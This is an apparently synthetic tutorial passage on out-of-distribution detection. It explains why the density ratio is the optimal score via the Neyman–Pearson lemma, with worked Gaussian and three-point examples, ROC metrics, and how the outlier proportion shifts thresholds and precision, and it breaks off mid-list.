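# The density ratio as the optimal score for out-of-distribution detection

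## What does it mean to treat outliers as draws from a second distribution?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether each input to a machine-learning system belongs with the data its developers had in mind or comes from somewhere else. Inputs that belong are in-distribution, and the rest are outliers. A system with a working detector can pass an outlier to a person or decline to answer when it might otherwise make a confident mistake.

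A common way to make the task precise is to assume that in-distribution inputs come from one probability distribution and outliers from a second. If both distributions are known, a 1933 result by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gives the best possible detector, which divides the outlier density at the input by the in-distribution density and flags the input if the ratio is large enough. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) showed that several established methods that look quite different all estimate this ratio or a score that ranks inputs the same way. How much the ratio helps depends on how well the second distribution describes the outliers that occur in practice.

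### A picture of none of the classes

ImageNet-1k is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes and the standard test bed for image classifiers. A classifier for it gives each photograph a probability for every class. These probabilities add up to one, and none is for "something else". Given a picture of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish outside the 1,000 classes, the classifier will still assign it to one of those classes. People have made the same mistake, originally labeling one such picture in ImageNet "electric ray".

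Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found that fish while searching ImageNet's validation set for images that show no ImageNet class. They kept 655 images of 522 kinds of object. They paired eight classifiers with 21 detectors and set each detector to accept 95% of the genuine ImageNet images. The best pair still accepted 64.4% of the outliers.

That figure depends on those 655 images as much as on the detectors. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) had earlier checked 5,879 images by hand to make sure that none contained an object from the 1,000 classes, and named the collection NINCO. With the best detector for each collection, one of the classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested accepted 16.9% of NINCO and 65.0% of their own images. Results also vary widely within NINCO. A detector that did well on the collection overall accepted 84% of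 the donuts, which the classifier tended to mistake for bagels.

A detector's performance also depends on what its designer knows about the outliers. Some models measure how well an image matches a written label, so a detector can compare the image's match to the 1,000 class names with its match to a list of other names. For one such model, the best detector without a list of other names accepted 71.8% of the 655 outliers. The figure fell to 51.3% with a list of plausible near-misses from a language model, and to 6.0% with the outliers' true names. Nobody has the true names in advance, so the 6.0% is a limit and not the result of a usable detector.

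### Two densities and a hidden coin

In NINCO, an outlier is an image that shows no object from any of the classes. This definition involves no probabilities, so by itself it is not enough to determine which of two detectors is better on average. That requires specifying how often each kind of input occurs. The usual notation is as follows.

- p_in(x) is the in-distribution density, the density of the inputs that the developers built the system for.
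- p_out(x) is the outlier density, the density from which, by assumption, outliers come.
- π is the outlier proportion, the probability that an input met in use is an outlier.
- p_mix(x) = (1−π)p_in(x) + πp_out(x) is the density of the inputs met in use.

The integral of a density over a region is the probability that an input falls there. The density's value at a single point is not a probability and can exceed one.

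The last line of the list is the mixture outlier model. A hidden coin toss selects p_out with probability π and p_in otherwise, and the selected distribution produces x. The detection task is to infer from x which distribution was selected. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, posed the problem in this form, with a hidden label of 0 or 1 for each image.

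This model redefines an outlier as an input drawn from the second distribution. Where the two densities overlap, the same x can come from either distribution, so no detector can always be right, however much data it was trained on.

The quantity that compares the two origins is the density ratio, also known as the likelihood ratio:

r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

If r(x) = 5, the outlier density at x is five times the in-distribution density. Larger values point to an outlier.

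Asking whether x came from the outlier distribution is different from asking whether x is rare among in-distribution data. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, illustrate the difference with in-distribution data from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers from N(0,ε²) with ε small. The outliers cluster around zero, where p_in is highest, so a detector that flags low values of p_in will miss nearly all of them. With ε = 0.1, the ratio p_out/p_in at zero is 10, which correctly indicates an outlier. Something similar seems to happen with real images. Earlier researchers fitted a density model to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and Wischik argue that this is not a paradox,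 because the density of a single distribution is not a tool for comparing two distributions.

### A running example

Take p_in = N(0,1) and p_out = N(2,1): two bell curves of the same width, with centres two units apart. Both densities carry the same constant 1/√(2π), where π is for once the number 3.14…, and it cancels in the ratio. What remains is

log r(x) = −(x−2)²/2 + x²/2 = −(x² − 4x + 4)/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2

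The x² terms cancel because the widths are equal, so the logarithm of the ratio is a straight line. It crosses zero at x = 1, halfway between the two centres.

| x | p_in(x) | p_out(x) | r(x) | log r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 0.0003 | −8 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.135 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.39 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.242 | 54.6 | 4 |

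The points −3 and 3 are equally rare under p_in, so a detector based only on rarity would treat them alike. Under the two-distribution model, 3 is very probably an outlier unless outliers are extremely scarce, while −3 is almost certainly an unusual in-distribution input.

### Scores, error rates and the ROC curve

A score is a function s that assigns each input a number, with higher numbers for inputs more likely to be outliers. A detector combines a score with a threshold t and flags x when s(x) > t. Its false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags, and its detection rate is the share of outliers it flags. Each rate is computed over only one of the two distributions, so neither depends on π.

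In the running example, flagging every x above 1 gives a false-alarm rate of 15.9% and a detection rate of 84.1%. Raising the threshold to 1.645 lowers the false-alarm rate to 5% and the detection rate to 63.9%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes it in one number.

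AUROC has a more direct reading. Pick one outlier and one in-distribution input at random. AUROC is the probability that the outlier has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(s(X_out) > s(X_in)) + ½ P(s(X_out) = s(X_in))

As the threshold falls through a finite sample, the curve moves one step to the right each time the threshold passes an in-distribution input. The height of the curve at that step is the share of outliers that score above that input. The area is the average of these heights, so it equals the probability that a random outlier scores above a random in-distribution input. An uninformative score has an area of 0.5 and a perfect one has an area of 1. In the running example with s(x) = x, the difference X_out − X_in is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so AUROC, the probability that this difference is positive, is 0.921.

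### Ranking, threshold and probability

A score ranks inputs, a threshold divides the ranking into two groups, and the score's value may or may not be usable as a probability. Ranking, thresholding and estimating probabilities are easy to confuse, but a detector can do one well and another badly.

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues proved that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that such scores also have the same error rates at matched operating points. In the running example, x, log r(x) = 2x − 2 and r(x) = e^(2x−2) therefore rank inputs identically. The threshold has to change with the scale, so the same detector can be written as x > 1, log r(x) > 0 or r(x) > 1.

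Choosing the threshold is a separate decision. Researchers typically set it so that 95% of held-out in-distribution data passes, as *AP-OOD* (2026) notes, which requires no outliers. The share of outliers detected still depends on which outliers are tested. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, applied the detector of Liang and colleagues to a CIFAR-10 classifier and fixed the false-alarm rate at 5%. The detector missed 4.3% of outliers from a set of shrunken ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of the house numbers. They stress that a deployed system must use one threshold, whereas benchmark figures are often computed with a different threshold for each outlier dataset.

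The probability that a given input is an outlier, or posterior outlier probability, follows from Bayes' rule:

P(outlier | x) = πr(x) / (πr(x) + 1 − π)

The probability that an input x is an outlier depends on π, the fraction of all inputs that are outliers, as well as on the ratio r(x). At x = 2, where r = 7.39, the probability is 0.88 if half of all inputs are outliers and 0.07 if one in a hundred is. For any fixed π between 0 and 1, the probability increases with r(x), so it ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio does.

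A score can rank inputs well even when its values are misleading as probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average probability for the predicted digit was 91%, which is far too high for noise. But real digits usually got even higher values, and the predicted probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. A threshold is easy to choose when scores are near 0 on all in-distribution inputs and near 1 on all outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues designed a metric that rewards such scores, but they acknowledge that this goal can conflict with accurate probabilities. In the running example with π = ½, an input at x = 1 is an outlier with probability exactly one half, so a score that reports this probability must be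 0.5 rather than close to 0 or 1.

### Which way up

Papers differ in which class they call positive, and the choice affects the numbers they report. Liang and colleagues, the benchmark paper *OpenOOD* (2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) call in-distribution inputs positive. Their false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, is the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, call outliers positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies that cite one another switch between the two conventions without saying so. The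 medical-imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) calls outliers positive but sets the threshold where 95% of in-distribution data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that would give every detector a false positive rate of 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the share of outliers accepted.

In the running example, both versions of FPR95 equal 36.1% because the two curves mirror each other. If we double the standard deviation of the outliers and keep x as the score, the two versions differ. The detector accepts 43% of outliers when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, but it raises false alarms on 90% of in-distribution inputs when it catches 95% of outliers. AUROC doesn't have this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same when we swap the classes and reverse the sign of the score.

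Papers also differ in which density they put in the numerator of the ratio. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, put the outlier density in the numerator, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues put it in the denominator, and Zhang and Wischik do each in turn. From here on, p_out is in the numerator, and a higher score points to an outlier. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, which equals one minus the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

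### What a developer may know

Developers nearly always have in-distribution samples, but sometimes they have no others, and then the data alone cannot determine p_out. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites impossibility results showing that detection is not learnable in general unless some assumption relates the two distributions or restricts the set of candidate detectors. The developer has to assume an outlier density, which raises the question of what happens when the real outliers differ from it.

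A deployed system also produces a log of unlabelled inputs. Most are in-distribution but some are real outliers, so the log is a contaminated sample, with density p_mix. Can we still recover the ranking and estimate π without knowing which inputs are outliers?

With separate samples from p_in and p_out, which Paplhám and colleagues take to be the standard setting, one can train a model to tell the two apart. Such a model can learn the density ratio without ever seeing either density, though the training sometimes fails. In practice the real outliers are unknown, so the outlier samples are usually surrogates, such as the large scrape of web images that Hendrycks and colleagues used. The p_out these surrogates come from may differ from that of the real outliers. This matters because Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found that most of the gain from fitting a detector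 to one outlier dataset vanishes on another.

In the running example, we know both densities exactly. This is the least realistic case, but it lets us ask why the ratio should beat every other score without having to account for estimation error.

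## Why is the density ratio the best score when both distributions are known?

Suppose a developer knows p_in and p_out exactly and can accept false alarms on at most 5% of in-distribution inputs. Flagging a small region around x adds the region's probability under p_in to the false-alarm rate and its probability under p_out to the detection rate. The ratio r(x) is therefore the gain in detection rate per unit increase in the false-alarm rate. The detector should flag the inputs with the highest ratio first and stop when the false-alarm rate reaches 5%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule that meets the 5% limit has a higher detection rate.

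### The lemma

Up to now a detector has either flagged an input or let it pass. The lemma also covers detectors that leave some decisions to chance, which statisticians call randomised tests. Let φ(x), a number between 0 and 1, be the probability that the detector flags x. An ordinary detector is the special case in which φ takes only the values 0 and 1. The two error rates from before become

false-alarm rate: A(φ) = ∫ φ(x) p_in(x) dx

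detection rate: D(φ) = ∫ φ(x) p_out(x) dx

If x can take only finitely many values, sums replace the integrals and nothing else changes.

Now fix a limit α between 0 and 1. The lemma states that there are a threshold t ≥ 0 and a probability η for which the detector

- φ*(x) = 1 where r(x) > t
- φ*(x) = η where r(x) = t
- φ*(x) = 0 where r(x) < t

has a false-alarm rate of exactly α, and that no detector with a false-alarm rate of at most α has a higher detection rate.

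Tabri (2026), in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, gives a recipe for t and η. Take t to be the smallest value for which the share of in-distribution inputs with r(x) > t is no more than α. That share may fall short of α, because many inputs can have a ratio of exactly t, and flagging all of them would overshoot. In that case the detector flags them with probability

η = (α − P_in(r > t)) / P_in(r = t)

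which uses up exactly what is left. Here P_in stands for probability under p_in. If inputs with r(x) = t have probability zero, there is no shortfall and η is irrelevant.

Inputs with p_in(x) = 0 and p_out(x) > 0 have an infinite ratio, and the detector always flags them because they cannot cause a false alarm. They are the only inputs it can flag when α = 0, while at α = 1 it can flag everything.

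### The proof

Let φ be any rival detector with A(φ) ≤ α, and look at the product

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (p_out(x) − t·p_in(x))

at a single x. Where r(x) > t, the second factor is positive. There φ*(x) = 1, and φ(x) can't exceed 1, so the first factor is zero or positive. Where r(x) < t, the second factor is negative and φ*(x) = 0, so the first factor is zero or negative. Where r(x) = t, the second factor is zero. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its integral:

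∫ (φ* − φ)(p_out − t·p_in) dx ≥ 0

Multiplying out gives four integrals, each of which is one of the rates defined above:

D(φ*) − D(φ) ≥ t · (A(φ*) − A(φ))

Since A(φ*) = α, A(φ) ≤ α and t ≥ 0, the right-hand side is at least zero, so D(φ*) ≥ D(φ), as claimed.

The proof uses its assumptions at different steps. The signs of the first factor depend on φ being a probability. The integrals are error rates only if in-distribution inputs come from p_in and outliers from p_out. If the outliers came from a third density, D would be a different integral and the inequality would no longer bound it. The last step assumes that the rival stays within the limit and that φ* reaches it exactly, for which φ* may need the coin at r(x) = t. The proof does not depend on the shape of the densities or the number of dimensions, so it applies to photographs as well as to single numbers.

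The lemma also applies outside outlier detection. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) use it to decide which plant species an app should list as candidates for a photograph. Their version replaces the densities with two arbitrary non-negative functions.

They also prove that the solution is essentially unique. Suppose a rival within the limit detects as many outliers as φ*. Then the integral above equals −t(α − A(φ)), which is at most zero. Since the integrand is non-negative, the integral must be zero, and so the integrand is zero almost everywhere. The rival can therefore differ from φ* only at ties, where r(x) = t, and on a set of inputs with probability zero.

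### Three points and a tie

An example small enough to check by hand has three possible inputs.

| Input | p_in | p_out | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| b | 0.08 | 0.30 | 3.75 |
| c | 0.02 | 0.40 | 20 |

With α = 0.05, the detector always flags c, which has the highest ratio. This adds 0.02 to the false-alarm rate, leaving 0.03 before the limit is reached. Always flagging b, which has the next highest ratio, would add 0.08, so the detector flags b with probability 0.03/0.08 = 0.375. The threshold t is therefore the ratio at b, 3.75, with η = 0.375, and the detection rate is 0.40 + 0.375 × 0.30 = 0.5125.

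Another detector could also flag c every time but use the remaining 0.03 of the false-alarm rate on a, flagging it with probability 0.03/0.90 = 1/30. Its false-alarm rate is the same 5%, and its detection rate is 0.40 + 0.30/30 = 41%. The product in the proof is zero at c, because the two detectors treat c alike, and zero at b, because p_out − t·p_in is zero there. At a, the product is (0 − 1/30) × (0.30 − 3.75 × 0.90) = 0.1025, which is exactly the difference of 10.25 percentage points between the two detection rates.

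Without randomization, a detector can flag only c under this limit, because adding b would raise the false-alarm rate to 10%. Flagging only c detects 40% of out-of-distribution inputs. Using the coin adds 11.25 percentage points here because the probability is concentrated on a few inputs. When the ratio varies continuously, ties have probability zero and an ordinary threshold is enough.

### The running example at a 5% limit

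This applies to p_in = N(0,1) and p_out = N(2,1), where log r(x) = 2x − 2. The ratio rises with x, so the earlier threshold of x = 1.645, which detects 63.9% of outliers, is the same as a threshold of t = 3.63 on the ratio. By the lemma, no detector with the same 5% false-alarm rate can detect more outliers.

A detector based only on rarity does worse. It has to flag |x| > 1.96 to keep false alarms at 5%, and it detects 51.6% of outliers. Half of its false alarms come from x < −1.96, where about four in 100,000 outliers fall.

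The best detector isn't necessarily a good one. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and centres a distance d apart, Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026), in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, write the lowest possible miss rate as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − d)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With α = 0.05, the best detector misses 74% of outliers at d = 1, 36% at d = 2 and 9% at d = 3. A low detection rate can thus mean that the score is poor or that the two distributions overlap, and only a comparison with the optimum can tell these apart.

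### Why the whole ROC curve is the highest possible

The proof holds for any limit, not just 5%. Changing the limit changes t and η but not the ranking of inputs by r(x). Any score combined with any threshold is a detector, so the ROC curve of r is at least as high as that of any other score at every false-alarm rate. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) draws the same conclusion. The curve of r therefore has the largest possible area under it (AUROC), and r also has the lowest possible FPR95.

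In the running example this maximum is the 0.921 found earlier. The rarity score |x| reaches 0.855. An outlier X_out has a larger absolute value than an inlier X_in exactly when the difference X_out − X_in and the sum X_out + X_in have the same sign. The difference and the sum are both normal with mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent because the two distributions have equal variances. Each is positive with probability 0.9214, so their signs match with probability 0.9214² + 0.0786² = 0.855, which is the AUROC.

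Having the highest ROC curve everywhere is a stronger property than having the largest area under the curve. The ROC curves of two imperfect scores can cross, so that one score is better when false alarms must be rare and the other when they may be common. A developer must then choose α before choosing between them. A developer who has r can put off that decision, because no other score is better at any α.

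When the ratio is the score, the slope of the ROC curve at threshold t is also t. Lowering the threshold slightly from t flags new inputs whose ratios are all close to t, so their probability under p_out is about t times their probability under p_in. The detection rate therefore rises by about t times as much as the false-alarm rate. Hajek and Kang (2022) prove the exact version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*. In the running example, the slope at x = 1.645 is 3.63, so raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 5.1% raises the detection rate by about 0.36 percentage points. At x = 0, the slope is 0.135.

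Moving along the curve from left to right means lowering t, so the slope never increases and the curve is concave. In the three-point example, the ROC curve consists of three straight segments, with corners at a false-alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 40%, and at 10% and 70%. The slopes are 20, 3.75 and 0.33, which are the ratios of c, b and a. Any score that separates the three inputs uses the same three segments in some order. *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016), a particle-physics paper, explains the lemma by saying that the best curve has the steepest segments first. In this example, that order gives an AUROC of 0.813. A score that ranks b above c puts the slope of 3.75 before the slope of 20, which makes a dent in the curve and lowers the AUROC to 0.787.

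Therefore, if a score's true ROC curve is not concave, the score does not rank inputs by r. A measured curve that is not concave is weaker evidence, since Hajek and Kang note that a curve computed from a finite sample is typically not concave even when the score is the exact ratio. A concave curve does not show that a score ranks inputs by r. In the running example, the rarity score's curve is concave but lies below the optimum.

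Hajek and Kang also derive a formula for the best possible AUROC. Draw two in-distribution inputs independently and let R and R′ be their ratios. Then

maximum AUROC = 1 − ½ E[min(R, R′)]

In the three-point example, the smaller ratio is 1/3 with probability 0.99, 3.75 with probability 0.0096 and 20 with probability 0.0004. Its mean is 0.374, so the formula gives 0.813 again. The formula needs only in-distribution inputs because p_out(x) = r(x)·p_in(x) wherever p_in(x) is positive, which means the ratio's values on those inputs already contain the information about the outliers.

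### Costs instead of a limit

A developer may have no particular false-alarm limit in mind and want to weigh the two kinds of error against each other. Let c_FA be the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a missed outlier. With outlier proportion π, the expected cost per input is

(1 − π) · c_FA · A(φ) + π · c_miss · (1 − D(φ))

At a given x, flagging contributes (1 − π)·c_FA·p_in(x) to this sum and passing contributes π·c_miss·p_out(x). No overall limit connects the decisions at different inputs, so the developer can simply choose the cheaper option at each one. Flagging is cheaper when

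r(x) > (1 − π)·c_FA / (π·c_miss)

This is again a threshold on the ratio. The costs and the outlier proportion change the threshold but not the ranking. Paplhám and colleagues attach costs c₁ and c₂ to the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, without a separate π, so their threshold is c₁/c₂.

Minimising expected cost and maximising detection under a false-alarm limit lead to the same family of detectors. If t is the threshold on the right-hand side above, dividing the expected cost by π·c_miss gives t·A(φ) + 1 − D(φ), which has the same minimiser. If another detector had a higher detection rate than the minimiser and no more false alarms, its cost would be lower, which is impossible. So a detector that minimises expected cost has the highest detection rate possible at its own false-alarm rate. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives the lemma this way.

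The cost view also gives an upper bound on detection that doesn't involve any particular detector. At each x the cheaper option costs the smaller of p_out(x) and t·p_in(x), so every detector satisfies

t·A(φ) + 1 − D(φ) ≥ ∫ min(p_out(x), t·p_in(x)) dx

Tabri bases a proof of the lemma on the right-hand side, which is the overlap between p_out and t·p_in. In the three-point example with t = 3.75, this overlap is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.075 = 0.675. A false-alarm rate of at most 0.05 adds at most 3.75 × 0.05 = 0.1875 to the left-hand side, so the miss rate is at least 0.4875 and the detection rate is at most 0.5125. This matches the 51.25% found earlier, so the bound is tight.

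With t = 1, the bound is the area that lies under both density curves. In the running example that area is 0.317, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any detector add up to at least 31.7%. The threshold x = 1 achieves this minimum, with both rates at 15.9%.

Minimising expected loss never requires randomisation, but meeting a fixed limit exactly can. At t = 3.75, flagging b and passing it give the same expected loss, so either choice is optimal. The 5% limit falls between the corners at 2% and 10%, so reaching it exactly requires choosing at random between the rules at those two corners.

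### Which changes of scale are harmless

Log r and the posterior outlier probability rank inputs in the same order as r, so they are also optimal scores, as *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes. A model that estimates any of the three exactly therefore gives an optimal ranking.

Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. If one is, the two scores order every pair of inputs the same way, including ties, and so have the same AUROC, which depends only on that order. For the other direction, take any two inputs x and y, and suppose every in-distribution input is x and every outlier is y. The AUROC is then 1 if the score ranks y above x, ½ if it ties them and 0 if it ranks y below x. Two scores with the same AUROC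 in all such cases must therefore order every pair of inputs the same way, so one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

Two scores can have the same AUROC on one benchmark by coincidence and still rank many inputs differently. Equal results on a benchmark therefore don't show that two methods use equivalent scores, which must have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions.

The word "strictly" also matters. If the ratio is capped at 3.75 in the three-point example, b and c get the same score. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector can then flag each of them only with probability one half, and it detects 35% of outliers instead of 51.25%. Rounding can also give different ratios the same score. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once its log-odds exceed about 17, so a detector that stores posterior probabilities loses the order among its most suspicious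 inputs, which storing log r avoids.

Unlike p_in alone, the ratio doesn't change when the inputs are measured on a different scale. Suppose a sensor in the running example reports y = e^x instead of x. This divides both densities at the corresponding point by e^x, which cancels in the ratio but not in p_in. The inputs x = −3 and x = 3 are equally rare on the original scale, but on the new one the density at the first is about 400 times the density at the second. Which inputs count as rare under p_in therefore depends on the scale. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that flagging low p_in is optimal if outliers are uniformly distributed, since r is then proportional to 1/p_in. That condition also depends on the scale, because a density that is uniform in x is not uniform in e^x.

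### One input, two densities and no labels

The lemma as used here applies to a detector that judges each input separately. If several inputs are known to share an origin, such as consecutive frames from one camera, judging them together can work much better. For independent inputs, the joint density is the product of the individual densities, so the optimal score is the product of the individual ratios, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. In the running example, judging three inputs from the same source together raises the best detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate from 64% to 97%. A majority vote of three detectors, with thresholds chosen to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, reaches only 91%. Aksoy and colleagues also point out that majority voting is not in general the same as the ratio test on several inputs.

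The lemma also requires both densities to be fully specified. It gives the best detector for outliers from p_out, but if the outliers could come from any of several distributions, there may be no detector that is best for all of them.

Finally, neither density contains information about what the system does with its inputs. A classifier of animal photographs and a model that estimates the animals' weights would have the same optimal outlier score if they received the same photographs. r(x) includes neither the class labels nor the loss that measures the classifier's mistakes. Paplhám and colleagues stress this because researchers often use outlier detection to test whether a model can detect when its predictions are unreliable.

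The density ratio and the expected prediction error rank inputs differently in a one-dimensional prediction problem where every relevant quantity is known exactly. Some inputs are scarce in the training data, and others have very noisy outcomes. The 20% of inputs with the highest density ratio lie where training data are scarce, while the 20% with the highest expected prediction error lie mostly where outcomes are noisy. At most 1% of the inputs in either group are also in the other.

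Real models show a similar gap. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well they detect outliers to CIFAR-10, and again by how well they identify the inputs on which a classifier does worse than the best possible predictor. The rank correlation between the two was 0.18 for outliers that resemble CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for outliers that do not, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation.

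## What does the outlier proportion change, the ranking or the threshold?

The outlier proportion π changes the threshold but not the ranking. Changing π multiplies every input's odds of being an outlier by the same factor, so the inputs stay in the same order. It does affect how many inputs are worth flagging and how many of the flagged ones turn out to be outliers.

### From the ratio to a probability

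The earlier formula for the posterior outlier probability follows from the mixture outlier model. Outliers contribute πp_out(x) to the density at x and in-distribution inputs contribute (1−π)p_in(x), and the probability is the outliers' share of the total:

P(outlier | x) = πp_out(x) / (πp_out(x) + (1−π)p_in(x)) = πr(x) / (πr(x) + 1 − π)

The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by p_in(x). Dividing again by πr(x), Zhang and Wischik arrive at

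P(outlier | x) = 1 / (1 + (1−π)/(πr(x)))

Here r(x) appears only once, and a larger r(x) makes the denominator smaller, so the probability rises with r(x) for every π strictly between 0 and 1. If π is 0 or 1, all inputs get the same probability, so it cannot be used to rank them.

The effect of π is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1−P):

log-odds = log r(x) + log(π/(1−π))

In the running example, the log-odds that x is an outlier are 2x − 2 plus a constant that decreases as outliers become rarer. At x = 3, the density ratio r is 54.6 whatever the outlier proportion π, but the probability that x is an outlier is 0.98 for π = 0.5, 0.86 for π = 0.1 and 0.36 for π = 0.01. In all three cases, x = 3 ranks above every smaller x.

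### Where the threshold goes

Suppose an input is an outlier with probability q. Flagging it costs (1−q)·c_FA on average, and passing it costs q·c_miss, so flagging is cheaper when

q > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version of this rule. He points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The proportion π is missing from the right-hand side because q already includes it. Writing q in terms of r(x) brings it back and gives the threshold on the ratio found earlier:

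r(x) > (c_FA/c_miss) · (1−π)/π

With equal costs, the threshold in the running example is x = 1 + ½ log((1−π)/π).

| | π = 0.5 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on r | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Threshold on x | 1.00 | 2.10 | 3.30 |
| False-alarm rate | 15.9% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| Detection rate | 84.1% | 46.1% | 9.7% |

When 1% of inputs are outliers, the threshold with the lowest error rate misses 90% of them. Its error rate is 0.95%, barely better than the 1% from never flagging anything. The score's AUROC is still 0.921, but the score is hardly worth using when misses and false alarms count equally. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold returns to x = 1 and the detector becomes useful again.

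Costs can also differ between inputs. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. The threshold is then lower for large payments, so the bank may refuse a large payment but approve a small one with a higher ratio.

### An exception: refusing difficult inputs as well

π can change the ranking if the system has a second reason to refuse an input. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, study a classifier that may refuse both outliers and in-distribution inputs that it would probably get wrong. They prove that the best score for refusal is

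expected loss at x + k · π/(1−π) · r(x)

The first term is the expected loss from predicting on x if x is in-distribution. The constant k is the extra loss from predicting on an outlier instead of refusing it.

Suppose k = 1 and there are two inputs. The first has a ratio of 2 and an expected loss of 0.05, and the second has a ratio of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.40. At π = 0.5 their scores are 2.05 and 0.90, so the first is the better candidate for refusal. At π = 0.01 the scores are 0.07 and 0.41, and the order reverses, because the classifier's mistakes matter more as outliers become rare. The earlier result still holds, since it covers only the task of telling outliers from in-distribution inputs, and the task here also takes the classifier's mistakes into account.

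### Which measures depend on π

Since the false-alarm rate and the detection rate don't depend on π, neither do the ROC curve, AUROC and FPR95. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, mixes the two groups:

precision = πD / (πD + (1−π)A)

where D is the detection rate and A the false-alarm rate. The running example with the threshold fixed at x = 1.645 shows the difference.

| | π = 0.5 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.01 |
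|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 63.9% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| Precision | 93% | 59% | 11% |
| Share of all inputs misjudged | 20.6% | 8.1% | 5.3% |

Of 10,000 inputs at π = 0.01, 100 are outliers, and the detector catches 64 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution inputs, so about 89% of its flags are false. A better score would not help much, because even a detector that caught every outlier would have a precision of only 17% at this proportion and false-alarm rate. To reach 50% precision, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about x = 2.9, where the detector catches 18% of outliers.

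Precision is also the average posterior outlier probability of the flagged inputs. At π = 0.01 that average is 11%, but the probability is 3.5% for an input just above the threshold and 36% for one at x = 3. Someone who can check only some of the flagged inputs should start with those that have the highest density ratios.

The last row of the table improves as outliers become rarer, although the detector hasn't changed. Tong (2013), in *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification*, gives a medical example of how this can mislead. If one tumour in a thousand is malignant, a test that misses half of the malignant ones and raises false alarms on 1% of the benign ones has an overall error of about 1%.

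### Benchmarks with balanced test sets

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, describe the usual test as one with equal numbers of in-distribution inputs and outliers. On that test the detector above has a precision of 93%, which is a poor guide to its precision when only one input in a hundred is an outlier. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same weakness in research on detecting hijacked agents, where none of eleven evaluations varied the share of positives.

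Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how large the resulting error can be. Their detector looks for economic announcements by scanning the price of stock-index futures for sudden moves. They ran it on three sets of dates:

- On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, every date had an announcement and precision was 100%.
- On first Fridays of the month, 82% of dates had one and precision was 91%.
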